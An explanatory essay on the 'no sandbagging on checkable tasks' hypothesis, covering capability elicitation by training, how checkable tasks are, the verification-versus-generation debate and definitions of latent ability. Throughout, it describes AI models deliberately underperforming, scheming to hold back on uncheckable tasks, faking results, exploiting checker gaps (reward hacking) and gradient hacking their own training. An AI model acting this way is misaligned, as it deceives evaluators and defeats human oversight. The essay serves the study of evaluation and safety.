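# Training a model on checkable results to bring out abilities it does not show

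## The question, and the terms needed to state it

Developers test language models to find out what they can do, but the scores can understate a model's abilities. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or it may have the ability but not show it when asked in the ordinary way. Researchers call an ability that a model has but does not show a "latent" or "hidden" capability, and they use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can. One method of elicitation is to train the model on tasks with checkable results, rewarding it whenever a result passes the check, and see whether the ability appears.

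In July 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, stated the hope behind this method as a hypothesis that people could debate. His post, *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* (Carlsmith, 2023), starts with an example. You don't know how to hack a particular computer, but a blue banana will appear on its screen only if someone has hacked it. You also have a model that can hack the computer but would rather do anything else. Can you train the model to make the banana appear?

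Carlsmith took the banana example from the researcher Carl Shulman, who had described it shortly before in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2023). In Shulman's version, the computer has no network connection and the model gets control of the keyboard. Shulman used the example to show that some results are easy to judge. If the banana appears, the people watching know the attack worked, even if they don't understand the exploit and would never have noticed it otherwise. He had in mind models trained to do their best against human safeguards, so that people could find out where the safeguards fail. Carlsmith added the model's reluctance, which makes the example a question about training.

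### How people train a model

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them.

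Training changes a model's weights, whereas a better prompt can improve an answer a good deal without changing them. The standard training method is gradient descent, which calculates, for all the weights at once, which small changes would improve a chosen measure of performance, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. Shulman speaks of looking for any way to "slightly jiggle the weights" so that an acceptable answer becomes more likely, which is a fair description of a single step. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training after that, on much less data, to produce a particular behaviour.

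One way to fine-tune a model is to train it to imitate demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well, written by people. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Another way is to let the model make its own attempts, score each one, and adjust the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), and the score is called the reward. An outcome reward scores only the final result. For the hacking task, it could be 1 if the banana appears and 0 if it doesn't, whatever commands the model typed.

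Often the task itself settles which of these is available. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes the point in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023): RL can train a model on tasks that people know how to evaluate but could not produce examples of. The banana task is one of those. You can't write a demonstration of the hack, because you don't know how to do it, but you can score any attempt by looking at the screen. (Whether the model will ever make an attempt worth rewarding is another matter, and much of the later dispute turns on it.)

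Carlsmith has black-box training in mind. His later notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describe a process that examines the model's output for the desired property and updates the model accordingly, while mostly ignoring how the model arrived at the output. Nobody inspects the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. "Black-box" also has another common meaning. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) uses it for methods that work from a model's behaviour alone and need no access to its weights, which is useful when a company offers its model only through an online interface. Black-box training in Carlsmith's sense does need that access, or at least a company willing to run the training, because it changes the weights. The opposite of this kind of training is elicitation that works directly on the model's insides.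 For example, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) intervenes on attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

### Sandbagging without intent

In everyday use, to sandbag is to perform below your ability on purpose. Much of the technical literature keeps this meaning. For instance, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberate underperformance. Carlsmith is also mostly concerned with the deliberate kind, since a model that wanted power over people would have reason to hide its abilities or spoil work that people gave it. But he admits that the word fits his hypothesis imperfectly, because the hypothesis also rules out unintended underperformance. For example, a model might fail to hack the computer because it doesn't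 know that it can. If training can't get it to succeed, that counts against the hypothesis just as much as a refusal would.

Carlsmith counts poor performance only if it occurs on a task that people can evaluate and persists after training that makes full use of their ability to evaluate it. He excludes an earlier, milder phenomenon with the same name, which Perez and colleagues discussed in 2022, in which models gave worse answers to users who seemed less able to judge the answers.

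Leaving intent out makes the hypothesis somewhat easier to test, because nobody has to establish what a model was trying to do. The harder problem is that sandbagging is a gap between what a model does and what it could do, and *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that what it could do may be unknown. The paper therefore tested for a tendency to hold back instead of measuring the gap. It gave models 135 harmless data-analysis tasks, told them that the set stood in for a test of dangerous capabilities, and looked at whether they would do worse under that belief. A drop in performance is evidence of a tendency to sandbag, but it doesn't measure how much a model is hiding on a real test of a dangerous skill.

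### The hypothesis, clause by clause

Carlsmith's "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis is roughly that, with rare exceptions, if a model that is not wildly superhuman can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training techniques are enough to make it do the task.

The model must already be able to do the task. In later notes, Carlsmith describes elicitation as getting a capability out of a model, as opposed to putting it in. If a model learns to hack computers from scratch during the training, its success doesn't show that it had a hidden ability. It is difficult to say what it takes for an ability to be "in" a model that doesn't show it, and Carlsmith called his own 2023 wording a rough gesture.

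People must be able to *check* the task, which for him means roughly that they can know that it has been done, even if they couldn't do it themselves. "People" here includes large teams running slow and expensive evaluations with whatever AI systems and other technology they can get.

The techniques must be *existing* ones, so a future method for reading a model's thoughts can't be used to defend the hypothesis. Carlsmith's example is fine-tuning by gradient descent. He doesn't require RL, though he suspects that some people would rather state the hypothesis as a claim about what RL can do. He also doesn't specify how much effort is allowed, which matters because an afternoon of fine-tuning is a very different test from a month of it by an expert team.

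The model must be *not wildly superhuman*. The post gives no separate argument for this limit, but the later notes suggest one. We normally trust a set of tests on a solar cell partly because we assume an ordinary company made the cell. An arbitrarily powerful AI might build a cell that passes the tests but doesn't work. So past some level of ability, people may wrongly believe they can check a model's results, and the hypothesis doesn't cover tasks whose results they can't check.

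The remaining phrase, *with rare exceptions*, means that a single task on which training fails to bring out a real ability does not refute the hypothesis. How reassuring the hypothesis is depends on which tasks are the exceptions, how many there are, and whether anyone can recognise them in advance.

### The version for tasks people can already do

Carlsmith also states a weaker hypothesis, "no sandbagging on performable tasks". The hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, if a model and people both have an ability, existing training can get the model to use it. This version replaces the condition that people can check the task with the condition that they can already do it, and drops the limit on superhuman models.

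This is a weaker claim because it covers fewer tasks. Shulman made the same comparison in the interview, saying that humans can confirm significantly more things than they can do themselves. It also requires less of the training, because when a model fails at something people know how to do, they can write demonstrations and use SFT to push it towards the right actions. With the banana computer, if all the model's attacks fail, people know that each one was wrong but not what a right one looks like, so they have no actions to push the model towards.

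The weaker hypothesis isn't trivially true, though. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) describes ways SFT might fail even if the model doesn't strategically interfere with its own training, which is the failure that discussions tend to concentrate on. A model might do a task best with a strategy people don't use, in which case imitating people would make it worse. Or SFT might need more demonstrations than anyone can supply. In either case, a well-meaning team with a fully cooperative model could still get a score below the model's real ability.

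Carlsmith said he was pretty unsure whether his main hypothesis was true, but he thought it worth investigating. In the later notes, he doubted that it held for every checkable task but thought it may well hold for a very wide range of the ones that matter. Shulman was more confident. He thought it possible but "relatively unlikely" that AI systems would systematically sandbag while being directly rewarded for doing well, and he wanted people to test this.

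### Why it matters

If the hypothesis is true, people can find out which checkable tasks a model can do and get the model to do them. They can do both even if the model is working against them.

Hubinger defines capability evaluations as tests of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to. He argues that asking the model is a poor test once models are advanced enough to recognise an evaluation, because nothing penalises a wrong answer and a model can give whichever answer suits it. Training the model on the task is meant to fix this. He also sketches a deliberately simplified scheme for using the results. If evaluations suggest that the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, developers may train it. Otherwise, they must first establish whether it would try. Such a scheme relies heavily on failed tests as evidence of what a model cannot do.

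How strong a hypothesis such a test needs depends on the danger. Carlsmith notes that the weaker hypothesis is the relevant one for testing whether a model could copy itself to other machines and keep itself running without human help, because people with AI assistance can already do many of the steps involved. If the only worry is that criminals will misuse a model, evaluators need to draw out the dangerous behaviour about as well as the criminals would, even if that falls short of the model's full ability.

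The other use is to get work done. Carlsmith's examples include finding and patching security holes, reporting evidence of misalignment (a model having aims its developers did not intend) when people can check that evidence, and helping to build tools that show what happens inside a model. The gains could build on each other, since AI systems that reliably do checkable work can help people check further work. Some of the work could also be within human ability. Shulman estimated in 2023 that perhaps a few hundred people were working to avert an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands were advancing what AI can do, and he thought there was a lot of room for AI labour to do what humanity could have done had it tried harder. Carlsmith's later series of essays lists failures of elicitation and evaluation among the fundamental concerns about using AI labour for safety.

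*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a more recent experimental paper, makes the same division between a model that hides a dangerous skill to avoid restrictions on its release and a model that holds back on safety work such as security review. It adds that a human reviewer or a weaker, trusted model usually judges the safety work, with no known right answer to compare against. So the hypothesis may not cover some of the work people would most like to get from a model that holds back.

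Under the hypothesis, the rare exceptions are a bigger problem for evaluating a model than for getting work done with it. Suppose people try to train a model on 200 checkable tasks. It is able to do 100 of them, and training succeeds on 95 of those. Someone who wanted the work done has 95 finished, checked tasks and goes without the other five. Someone who wanted to know the model's limits has 105 failures to interpret. The model can't do 100 of those tasks and can do five, but the results look the same. If the evaluators knew beforehand which sorts of task were likely to be exceptions, they could mark those as untested and trust the remaining failures. If they don't know, any failure could be an exception. The overall rate of exceptions, about one failure in 21 here, may not reassure them much, since a model that holds back on purpose has most reason to do so on the skills that worry evaluators.

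Some requests for work also include an evaluation. Suppose people ask a model to find security holes in a program. They can confirm and repair each hole it reports, and if it leaves some out, they miss only those. But if they then ask whether any holes *remain* and the model finds none, they are relying on its failure to find any as evidence that none exist. Carlsmith accepts that such an answer is hard to use unless they can rule out sandbagging.

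## What makes a task checkable

Carlsmith calls a task checkable if people can know that it has been done. A footnote in his post adds that they must be able to rule out distortions of what they perceive. For example, if a model tampered with your retinas so that you saw a blue banana on a screen that didn't show one, you would be sure, wrongly, that it had hacked the computer. Carlsmith thinks people can often rule out such distortions.

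Whether a task is checkable depends on the task itself, who checks the result, what equipment they have, and how the model could mislead them. A blue banana on the screen is good evidence of a hack if the model controls only a keyboard, but much weaker evidence if people watch the screen through a camera whose feed the model can edit.

### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker is whatever decides whether an output counts as a success. It makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that doesn't do the task, and a false rejection when it fails an output that does. Suppose it wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of failed attempts and wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of successful ones. If each pass earns a reward of 1, a successful attempt earns 1 − *r* on average and a failed one earns *a*. Success therefore pays better than failure by

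1 − *r* − *a*.

If a checker's errors are random, even a mediocre checker moves training in the right direction. Suppose it passes 20% of failures and rejects 20% of successes. Successes then pass 80% of the time and failures 20%, so the training signal is weaker than with a perfect checker and training needs more attempts. The signal disappears only when the two error rates add up to 100%, because successes and failures are then equally likely to pass.

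But a checker's errors usually have causes. Suppose a set of tests for a program never tries an empty input. It will then pass every program whose only fault is that it crashes on one. For programs of that kind *a* is 1, and training has no reason to prefer a correct program. Since reinforcement learning makes whatever passes more common, a model that stumbles on such a gap may come to rely on it. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far too low afterwards. (This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.)

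False acceptances do the most damage when real successes are rare, which is likely when training is meant to bring out an ability the model doesn't show. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a checker that accepts 1% of failures (*a* = 0.01) and rejects 10% of successes (*r* = 0.1) passes nine of the successes and about ten of the 990 failures, so more than half of the passes are false. If those ten failures have nothing in common, the model won't learn much from them, while the nine successes may share a method that training can strengthen. But if the failures share a trick, it gets about as much reward as the real ability. If 500 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, only about 1% of the same checker's passes would be false.

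Random false rejections mostly slow training down, but systematic ones can teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a reviewer who rejects every unfamiliar method trains the model to avoid unfamiliar methods, including any that work better than the reviewer's own. In an evaluation, false rejections lower the model's score, and evaluators may mistake the checker's errors for a limit of the model.

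### What the check is about

One working attack proves that a program has a security hole. Testing cannot prove that no holes remain, because it covers only a sample of what an attacker could try. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, but someone has to find it.

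Many ordinary requests, such as "write a secure program" or "write a plan with no hidden message in it", contain a claim that has to hold in every case. The model produces a single output, but to accept it people have to know that something is absent, such as a security flaw or a hidden message.

A check may also concern how or why the model produced an output. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation, which looks at who or what produced the output. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could read it closely, or you could ask who wrote it and how. Most real evaluations mix the two. When a colleague hands you a piece of research, you often have good evidence that they were trying to do it well. Such evidence may be harder to get for an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on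 checking the output.

An outcome reward depends only on the output. Suppose a model is rewarded for hacking a computer, and a banana appears if it succeeds. The banana shows people that the hack worked, but not whether the model used a method they would have allowed or left itself a way back in. People could also supervise the steps as well as the result. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends this approach and names long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research among the tasks it suits. The approach requires people who can judge the steps, and in this example they can't because they don't understand the hack.

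### Kinds of checker

The main kinds of checker differ in the mistakes they tend to make, the resources each attempt takes, and whether they can give partial credit.

| Checker | Typical errors | Cost and delay per attempt | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Passes lucky guesses; rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Almost none once someone has the answers | None on a single question |
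| Unit tests (small automatic tests of a program) | Pass programs whose faults lie outside the tests | Usually seconds or minutes of computing | The share of tests passed |
| Formal proof verifier | Very few about the proof itself, but the formal statement may not say what people meant | Usually little computing, but much work to write the statement | Usually none, unless people split the proof into parts |
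| Observed event | Passes a staged or faked event | From a moment (the banana) to years (a medical outcome) | Only if the event comes in degrees |
| Expert judgement | Passes plausible mistakes; rejects unfamiliar ideas | Hours to weeks of expensive time | Yes, though experts disagree |
| Rubric (a list of criteria) scored by a model | Repeats the scoring model's blind spots | Seconds, and cheap | Yes, criterion by criterion |

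An answer key can serve as a checker only if someone already has the answers. In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim distinguishes problems that come with their own test, such as a coding task with test cases, from problems such as competition mathematics, which become checkable only with privileged information, meaning the true answers. This distinction matters for Carlsmith's main hypothesis, whose hard cases are tasks that people can check but can't do. People can write a key for those tasks only if they got the answers some other way, such as by running an experiment whose result the model hasn't seen or by building the problem backwards from its solution.

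A formal verifier such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, almost never accepts a bad proof, but it can only check the statement that people gave it. That may be enough for a theorem in algebra, but to prove that an AI system is safe, people also need a formal definition of "safe" and a formal model of the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that this leaves the problem unsolved, because someone must still show that the model matches the real world.

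Having language models score work against a rubric is the cheapest way to extend checking to ordinary writing. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several models have found the claims accurate, the logic consistent and the central idea new. He expects the practice to spread from mathematics and programming, where people already use Lean and unit tests. Such a checklist is less reliable than Lean, which applies fixed rules. A language model has to judge whether an idea is new, and a model in training can learn what sways that judgement.

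Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), lists what a checker should be like if people want to train on it. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Verifying a solution takes a few seconds.
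3. People can verify many solutions at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. The checker can rank solutions to the same problem, so that a better one earns more.

Wei's conditions are stricter than Carlsmith's definition, which allows large teams running slow and expensive evaluations. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 scored attempts. If an expert takes an hour to score each one, the scoring takes about 50 years of full-time work. The task is checkable in Carlsmith's sense, but hardly anyone could afford to train on it this way. Wei's example of a slow check is testing a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose the diet in a moment, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. The banana task does well on most of the five conditions, provided that people can set up many copies of the computer.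 It fails the fifth because the screen stays blank whether an attack nearly works or has no chance of working.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei points out that a competition problem is trivial to check once you have the answer key, and that a good set of test cases lets you check code without reading it. Anthropic has done something similar for parts of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. For a study of ten alignment failures, such as giving in to a user's mistaken belief, it chose a target model, a scoring metric and an evaluation procedure in advance, so that every attempt would get a score. Someone still has to judge whether a better score means a safer model.

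As evidence for his law, Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has now solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark failing any of the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. The sample therefore contains few tasks that are hard to verify, so it can't show how much worse AI does on those. The law also applies only to tasks that are possible to solve. Even a perfect checker can't reward a model that never makes a successful attempt.

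### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the optimism about supervising capable models rests on the idea that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended this idea in 2022 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that people could not verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thought verification was far easier than generation in practically every field of research and development. It is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and to confirm that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena than to invent it. If someone claims to have built a good computer chip, you can test the claim by running programs on the chip.

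He attached conditions to some of these examples. Judging someone else's software is easier than writing it if you can try it out, get clear explanations and have the author write good tests. Machine learning papers often don't contain enough data for readers to judge them, so readers may need the code or an independent replication. He thought the claim also held for philosophy and ideas about alignment, though he granted the evidence there was less objective.

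John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed the same year in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He traced the intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can verify quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. But NP contains only problems that are easy to verify, so Wentworth concluded that verifying is easier than generating *where verifying is easy*, which is a much weaker claim.

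He then gave an example in which checking is harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that eventually halts, but no general method can decide whether any given program halts. In Wei's examples, a sudoku takes far longer to solve than to check, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it.

The first reply under Wentworth's post compares his example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If a pile is barely over six inches, you may not be able to tell whether it qualifies, but you can ask for a taller one. Similarly, you can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Another commenter adds that you can ask for a proof along with the program and reject any proof that is too hard to follow.

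This is sensible advice for someone delegating work, and it shows that the person who sets a task has some control over how checkable it is. But following the advice leads to more false rejections. A model might be able to solve a problem only in a way that people can't follow, and a checker that rejects all such work would score the solution as a failure. That may be acceptable to someone who wants usable work, but it is a serious flaw in a test of what the model can do.

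A defender of Wentworth's argument answered that the real difficulty comes from adversaries, who will look for work that seems obviously fine to the person checking it but isn't. They added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The person who wrote the first reply accepted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. They thought this mattered less than it seems, because AI systems can point out flaws and people can usually verify a flaw once it is pointed out. In results from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, they found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when shown them.

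The defender replied that if some flaws were hard to verify even when pointed out, people mostly wouldn't notice them, so the lack of known examples proves little. That is a fair concern in fields where claims are ultimately judged by opinion. It is easier to answer in software because, as the first commenter noted, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can attack the system and show the result.

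Wentworth later returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. His best guess was that Christiano thinks verification is generally *easy*, which is a stronger claim than saying it is easier than generation. He said that if he adopted that one assumption, most of his views about AI would match Christiano's. The two therefore disagree mainly about how hard verification is in absolute terms, which is also what matters for training. If a problem takes ten years to solve and five to check, checking is easier than solving but still too slow for reinforcement learning.

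In the comments under Carlsmith's post, one reader doubted that people can check more tasks than they can do, since an AI might create a fake solution that feels more real than the actual one. Another answered that such a task isn't checkable by Carlsmith's definition. The first replied that rather few tasks would then be checkable, though this might not always matter. For example, a model asked to hack a computer and turn the whole screen green might leave one pixel unchanged. It would fail the task as set but still show that it can hack the computer.

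The appeal to the definition is correct, but it rules out counterexamples based on faked results by narrowing the hypothesis. The better models become at faking results, the fewer tasks the hypothesis covers. Because a perfect fake looks just like a success, the results don't show when a task has dropped out. Anyone who relies on the hypothesis therefore needs a separate reason to believe that the model in question can't fake the result.

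### A factorisation, a patch and a research proposal

Factorisation is a nearly ideal example for Christiano's argument. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. A wrong answer can't pass the check, because the wrong numbers give the wrong product. The person setting the problem starts from the primes, so they know the answer even though they could not have worked it out from the product.

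A small change to the task makes it an example that supports Wentworth's argument. Suppose you ask for any large number that is the product of exactly two primes. A model can easily make one by multiplying two primes, but if it gives you only the product, you would have to factor it to be sure. Asking for the two primes as well makes the check easy again. Sending unclear work back has no drawback here, because a model that made its number this way already has the primes.

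Some claims about a software patch are easier to check than others. People can check whether it stops a known attack by running the attack before and after applying the patch. They can also run the program's tests to check that it still does its job, at least in the cases the tests cover. The claim that the patch opens no new hole is harder to check because it covers everything an attacker might try. A model could deliberately write a patch that stops the known attack but allows a different one. Reviewers with AI help would have a fair chance of finding the new hole, and could prove it exists by breaking in, but failing to find one wouldn't prove the patch was safe. So developers can train a model to repair known holes with some confidence in the check, but not to certify that a program is secure. A formal proof might make certification checkable, but writing down exactly what the program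 should do can be as hard as writing the program.

A research proposal can be even harder to check, especially one for making a future, more capable AI system safe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) explains that researchers can't test such a system by putting it where it could do serious harm and watching. They have to measure proxies, such as its performance on honesty tests, and then judge how much the results reveal about what they care about. Carlsmith notes that experts already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. Expert review can be slow to find a mistake even when there is no deception and the field has clear standards. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before someone found the flaw.

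Some proposals are easier to check than others, though. Carlsmith divides research into tasks that aim to raise some number, normal science, and conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He is optimistic about the first two, since people have a good record of evaluating normal science, and he thinks much alignment research belongs there. People can check much of a proposal if it predicts the result of an experiment they can run soon. Christiano's view is most convincing when the model can produce something that settles the matter, such as a pair of factors, a working attack or a prediction that comes true. Wentworth's doubts are harder to dismiss when the only available check is expert opinion.

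### Using checked work to check more

Carlsmith's idea that AI systems can help people check further work has a recursive form. Let S be the set of tasks that people can check without AI help. If the hypothesis holds for S, people can get capable models to do those tasks. They can then use these models as assistants to check a larger set of tasks, S+. If the hypothesis holds for S+ too, they gain better assistants and can check an even larger set, S++, and so on.

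In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives an example that fits the first step. If a model writes an entire code base, people will struggle to evaluate it because they are not good at finding all of the many subtle bugs it may contain. If a second model points out possible bugs, it is much easier to decide whether each one is real. In Carlsmith's terms, confirming a reported bug belongs to S, and a thorough review of the code base might belong to S+.

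The review also depends on the bugs that the assistant doesn't report. People can plant some bugs, reward the assistant for finding them, and count how many it misses. But that count is a reliable guide to the other bugs only if the assistant looks just as hard for those.

Rare exceptions to the hypothesis can also add up, as Carlsmith mentions in passing. Suppose a check in S+ depends on ten tasks in S, and training gets the model to do each of them with probability 0.95. If the failures are independent, the model does all ten about 60% of the time. A check in S++ that depended on ten such checks would work less than 1% of the time.

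Real checks needn't be so fragile, because people can use several assistants and compare their findings. If three assistants each miss a given flaw 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. But their errors may not be independent. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that errors in automated research will be correlated, partly because the AI agents share weights and the studies share assumptions and methods. In the extreme case, three copies of the same model always miss the same flaws, and the chance that all three miss a given flaw stays at 10%.

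The people at the top of this chain must also understand enough to use the help. Carlsmith doubts that such help could enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to evaluate new research in string theory. An assistant can break an argument into steps and explain each one, but a person who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one ends up trusting the assistant. The task is then not checkable in Carlsmith's sense, even if the assistant is right.

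For tasks that people still can't check well, Carlsmith suggests studying how a model behaves on tasks they can check well and using that to predict its behavior on the rest. This could work even if nobody can read the model's internal workings, but he stresses that people would first have to detect or prevent scheming, in which a model deliberately misleads them to gain power. A scheming model that could tell which tasks people can check might do honest work on those and hold back on the others.

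## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not show

A check can settle whether an attempt at a task succeeded. But *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* is about models that could succeed and don't, so "capable" has to mean more than "has succeeded so far". In the comments, one critic argued that the post leaves the meaning of "capable" open, and that the hypothesis as worded is untrue, tautological or too imprecise to judge.

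The tautology comes from a common definition of capability. According to the critic, papers up to then had counted a model as capable of a task if people could quickly fine-tune it to do the task. With that definition, the hypothesis becomes that if people can quickly fine-tune a model to do a task, then existing training can get it to do the task. No experiment could count against this, because whenever fine-tuning failed, the model would count as incapable of the task.

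A definition can also be too generous, such as one that counts a model as capable of a task if *any* amount of training would make it do the task. A model that has never seen a word of French would then count as capable of translating French, because enough training would teach it. Evaluators who couldn't get a translation out of it would have "missed" an ability that it doesn't have in any useful sense.

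### Seven test cases

The critic listed seven situations that they found plausible and thought would probably refute a reasonable reading of the hypothesis. In each one, somebody concludes that a model can't do a task, and later somebody gets it to do the task.

1. **A better prompt.** You look for a prompt that works and give up. Someone else spends the same amount of time and finds one. Unless their prompt gave the answer away, the model had the ability and you missed it.
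2. **A better attempt all round.** This time you both try many current techniques, including fine-tuning and chain of thought (having the model write out its reasoning before it answers). If you still miss the ability, a broad search with standard tools isn't enough to rule one out.
3. **More money.** A model cost $100 million to pre-train. After $1,000 of fine-tuning it succeeds half the time. After $1 million of fine-tuning, on a correspondingly larger dataset, it succeeds 95% of the time. The small run may have failed to bring out an ability, or the large run may have taught the model a new one.
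4. **Better data.** The second run also costs $1,000, but it uses a much more carefully chosen dataset, and success again rises from 50% to 95%. Extra computing can't explain the gain, though better examples can also be better lessons.
5. **Later methods.** Testers in 2023 find that GPT-4 can't do a task. In 2033 someone tries again with the same data, similar computing power and ten more years of technique, and GPT-4 does well. If it had the ability in 2023, the techniques of 2023 were not enough to bring it out.
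6. **An expert's advice.** An expert in the subject reads the model's failed attempts, works out where it goes wrong and writes guidelines, which go into the prompt. The model now succeeds. The guidelines may have reminded it of things it knew, or told it things it didn't.
7. **Another AI's advice.** An AI system writes the guidelines instead. It may be a larger model, or one that people have engineered for the subject. Now it also matters whether help from other AI systems counts as an existing technique.

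### A repair with numbers in it

Another commenter proposed separate definitions for "capable" and "can get it to do the task". The definition of "capable" depends on whether the model can gradient hack, that is, deliberately interfere with its own training to keep it from having the intended effect.

A model that can't gradient hack is capable of a task if fine-tuning it on a small set of demonstrations, say at most 1,000, would make it start doing the task. The demonstrations are hypothetical, written by a team that knows how to do the task and produces a reasonable dataset, but doesn't tailor it to make ideal changes to this particular model's weights.

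A model that might be able to gradient hack, but is well described as having certain goals, is capable of a task if it would do the task when doing so served those goals. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that gradient hacking supervised fine-tuning would be hard for the models of its time. Its evidence comes from work on tamper resistance, which tries to make models withstand fine-tuning. If that is right, the test with demonstrations is the one that applies to those models. Neither test covers a model that can interfere with its training but has no clear goals.

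Under this proposal, people "can get" a model to do a task if they could make it do the task by any method, given a large budget for research and computing, such as 1% of the cost of pre-training.

Making the demonstrations hypothetical removes the tautology. In the banana example, the demonstrations would be 1,000 records of successful attacks, written by expert hackers who know the exploit. The model can hack the computer if fine-tuning on those records would make it do so. The real evaluators don't have these records. They have only a screen, a large budget and whatever attempts the model makes, and it is an open question whether those are enough.

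When people can already do a task, though, the real evaluators can do what the imagined team does. If 1,000 demonstrations would make the model do the task, the evaluators can write them and train the model on them, provided they can afford to. So this definition makes the weaker hypothesis about performable tasks nearly a tautology, unless the model can gradient hack.

### Which cases would refute the hypothesis

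Given these definitions, the critic agreed that the better prompt, the extra money, the advice from an expert, and the advice from another AI would not refute the hypothesis. In each case, people get the model to do the task using methods they already have. The $1 million run, for example, costs 1% of the $100 million spent on pre-training. If the model had the ability before that run, existing training methods brought it out within the budget, and if the larger dataset taught it the ability, the hypothesis does not cover it.

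The critic still thought the 2033 methods would refute the hypothesis and that the better dataset probably would too. Which attempt would be better overall would depend on the details.

The other commenter replied that the 2033 case also depends on how much each attempt cost. If both were cheap, the result is weak evidence of what a serious effort in 2023 could have done, since a cheap attempt could easily fail and then succeed with ten more years of know-how. If both cost around 1% of pre-training, the later one may well have given GPT-4 an ability it didn't have before. The commenter ultimately cared about whether GPT-4 could have used the ability to try to take over, and before that later attempt it may have been unable to, however motivated it was.

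They treated the better dataset in the same way. A failed $1,000 run followed by a successful $1,000 run would not refute the hypothesis. But a success with $1,000 of computing and a better dataset would refute it if a competent team had first spent about $1 million, revising its approach many times, and failed. Months later, after only skimming the earlier comments, the critic said they thought they agreed with all of this.

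So none of the seven cases is a clear refutation as first described. The clearest refutation would be a case where a large effort fails and a small one later succeeds on the same model. The small size of the second effort makes it unlikely that it taught the model much, and the first failure shows that a serious effort with existing methods was not enough. The 2033 case could take this form if a well-funded team failed to get GPT-4 to do a task in 2023, and by 2033 people had learned to do the task themselves and found that a few hundred ordinary demonstrations were enough.

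This is difficult for evaluators because the attempt that succeeds with few resources comes after the one that fails with many. In 2023 they would have seen only the failure, which they would also have seen if GPT-4 lacked the ability.

### A thousand abilities and one budget

A budget of 1% of the pre-training cost is reasonable if evaluators want to bring out a few important abilities, or can bring them all out at once. The commenter who proposed it saw that it doesn't work for 1,000 abilities that each need a separate attempt. With the $100 million model, each attempt could cost up to $1 million, so all 1,000 could cost $1 billion, ten times as much as the pre-training. If the evaluators divided a single $1 million budget among the abilities, each would get $1,000, the same amount spent on the run that reached only 50% in the critic's example.

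Low-effort attempts to bring out an ability through training often fail for reasons unrelated to sandbagging, such as poor training settings. A prediction that they will almost always succeed is therefore easy to refute, and refuting it provides little evidence about whether models sandbag.

The commenter wasn't sure how to solve this but suggested one possibility. If a model systematically sandbags, its failures on different tasks may have the same cause. People could pick ten abilities at random, make an expensive effort to bring out each one, and hope that this trains the model to try its best on everything else. Ten such efforts would cost 10% as much as pre-training, which is a lot but not absurd.

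The plan depends on the model having one general tendency to hold back. If the model hides different abilities for different reasons, ten tasks may not be enough. Suppose it hides 50 of the 1,000 abilities, and training on other tasks doesn't affect those 50. A random sample of ten would include none of them about 60% of the time. The plan also doesn't fix failures that have separate causes unrelated to holding back, such as a bad prompt for one task and badly formatted data for another.

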